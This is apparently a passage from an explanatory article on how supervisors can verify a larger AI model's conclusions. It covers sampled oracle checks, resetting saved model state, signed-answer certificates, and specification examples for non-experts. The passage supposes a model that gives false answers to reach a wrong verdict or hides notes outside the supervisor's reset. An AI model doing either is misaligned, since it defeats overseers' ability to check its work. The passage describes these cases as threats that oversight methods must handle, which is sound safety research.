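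Guan and colleagues avoid that assumption for robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. Suppose the records contain 10,000 passages, the larger model lists the expert's supposed opinion on each, and the correct verdict would stay the same if as many as 5% of the answers changed. If the larger model reaches the wrong verdict from its list, more than 500 of its answers must be false. An expert who judges 270 randomly chosen passages then has less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing all the false answers.

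The supervisor also has to confirm that the verdict follows from the list, without going through the whole calculation. The larger model encodes its answers and its calculation in a redundant form, as in a probabilistically checkable proof. The supervisor saves the model's state once the encoding is complete, instead of demanding a hash tree. The supervisor then asks for one entry, restores the saved state, and asks for another. Because the model has no memory of the earlier questions, it can't adapt its answers to them.

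In an experiment, Guan and colleagues used a small image classifier as the oracle. The verifier needed a median of about 76 answers from it, even for a computation that used 67 million. The verifier was faster than the full computation only when the computation made more than about seven million oracle calls, though with a human oracle, asking fewer questions would matter far more. The method needs no cryptographic assumptions, but the supervisor must control the machine that runs the larger model. If the model can store notes somewhere that the supervisor doesn't reset, the guarantee fails.

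Requiring robustness is a serious restriction. If the question is whether any of 10,000 actions was dangerous, a single false answer can change the result, and sampling fails as it does for a proof with one bad step. Many of the questions that matter most for safety have this form.

Chiesa and colleagues offer a solution that doesn't require robustness. The expert signs each answer, and the larger model produces a succinct certificate that it holds signed answers supporting its conclusion. The certificate keeps the records secret and saves the supervisor time, but the expert still has to answer every question the computation requires.

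They also prove that some such change is necessary for secrecy. Suppose a company claims to have a secret molecule that passes every laboratory test. A cheat could pick a molecule at random, invent passing results for it, and otherwise behave exactly like an honest company. To catch the cheat, the verifier has to ask the laboratory about that molecule. A verifier who can ask about the cheat's molecule must also learn an honest company's molecule. If the laboratory signs its results, the cheat has no signed results to show, and the verifier doesn't have to ask.

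### A person who cannot read formal statements

A member of parliament or a hospital manager may have permission to see everything and a computer that can run the full check. But if the check succeeds, they learn only that a statement they can't read has a proof. They would learn the same thing from a certificate, although it takes up fewer bytes.

People who can't read a formal specification could ask an AI system to translate it into English, but the translation might be wrong. Concrete cases are easier to judge. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could generate examples where two proposed specifications disagree. For a medical robot, one definition of harm might forbid a vaccination because the needle breaks the skin, while another might allow it. A hospital manager can say which is right without reading either definition. Enough such examples can reveal a bad specification,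 but they can't show that a specification is right in untested cases, so the manager depends on someone who can read the specification to check those.
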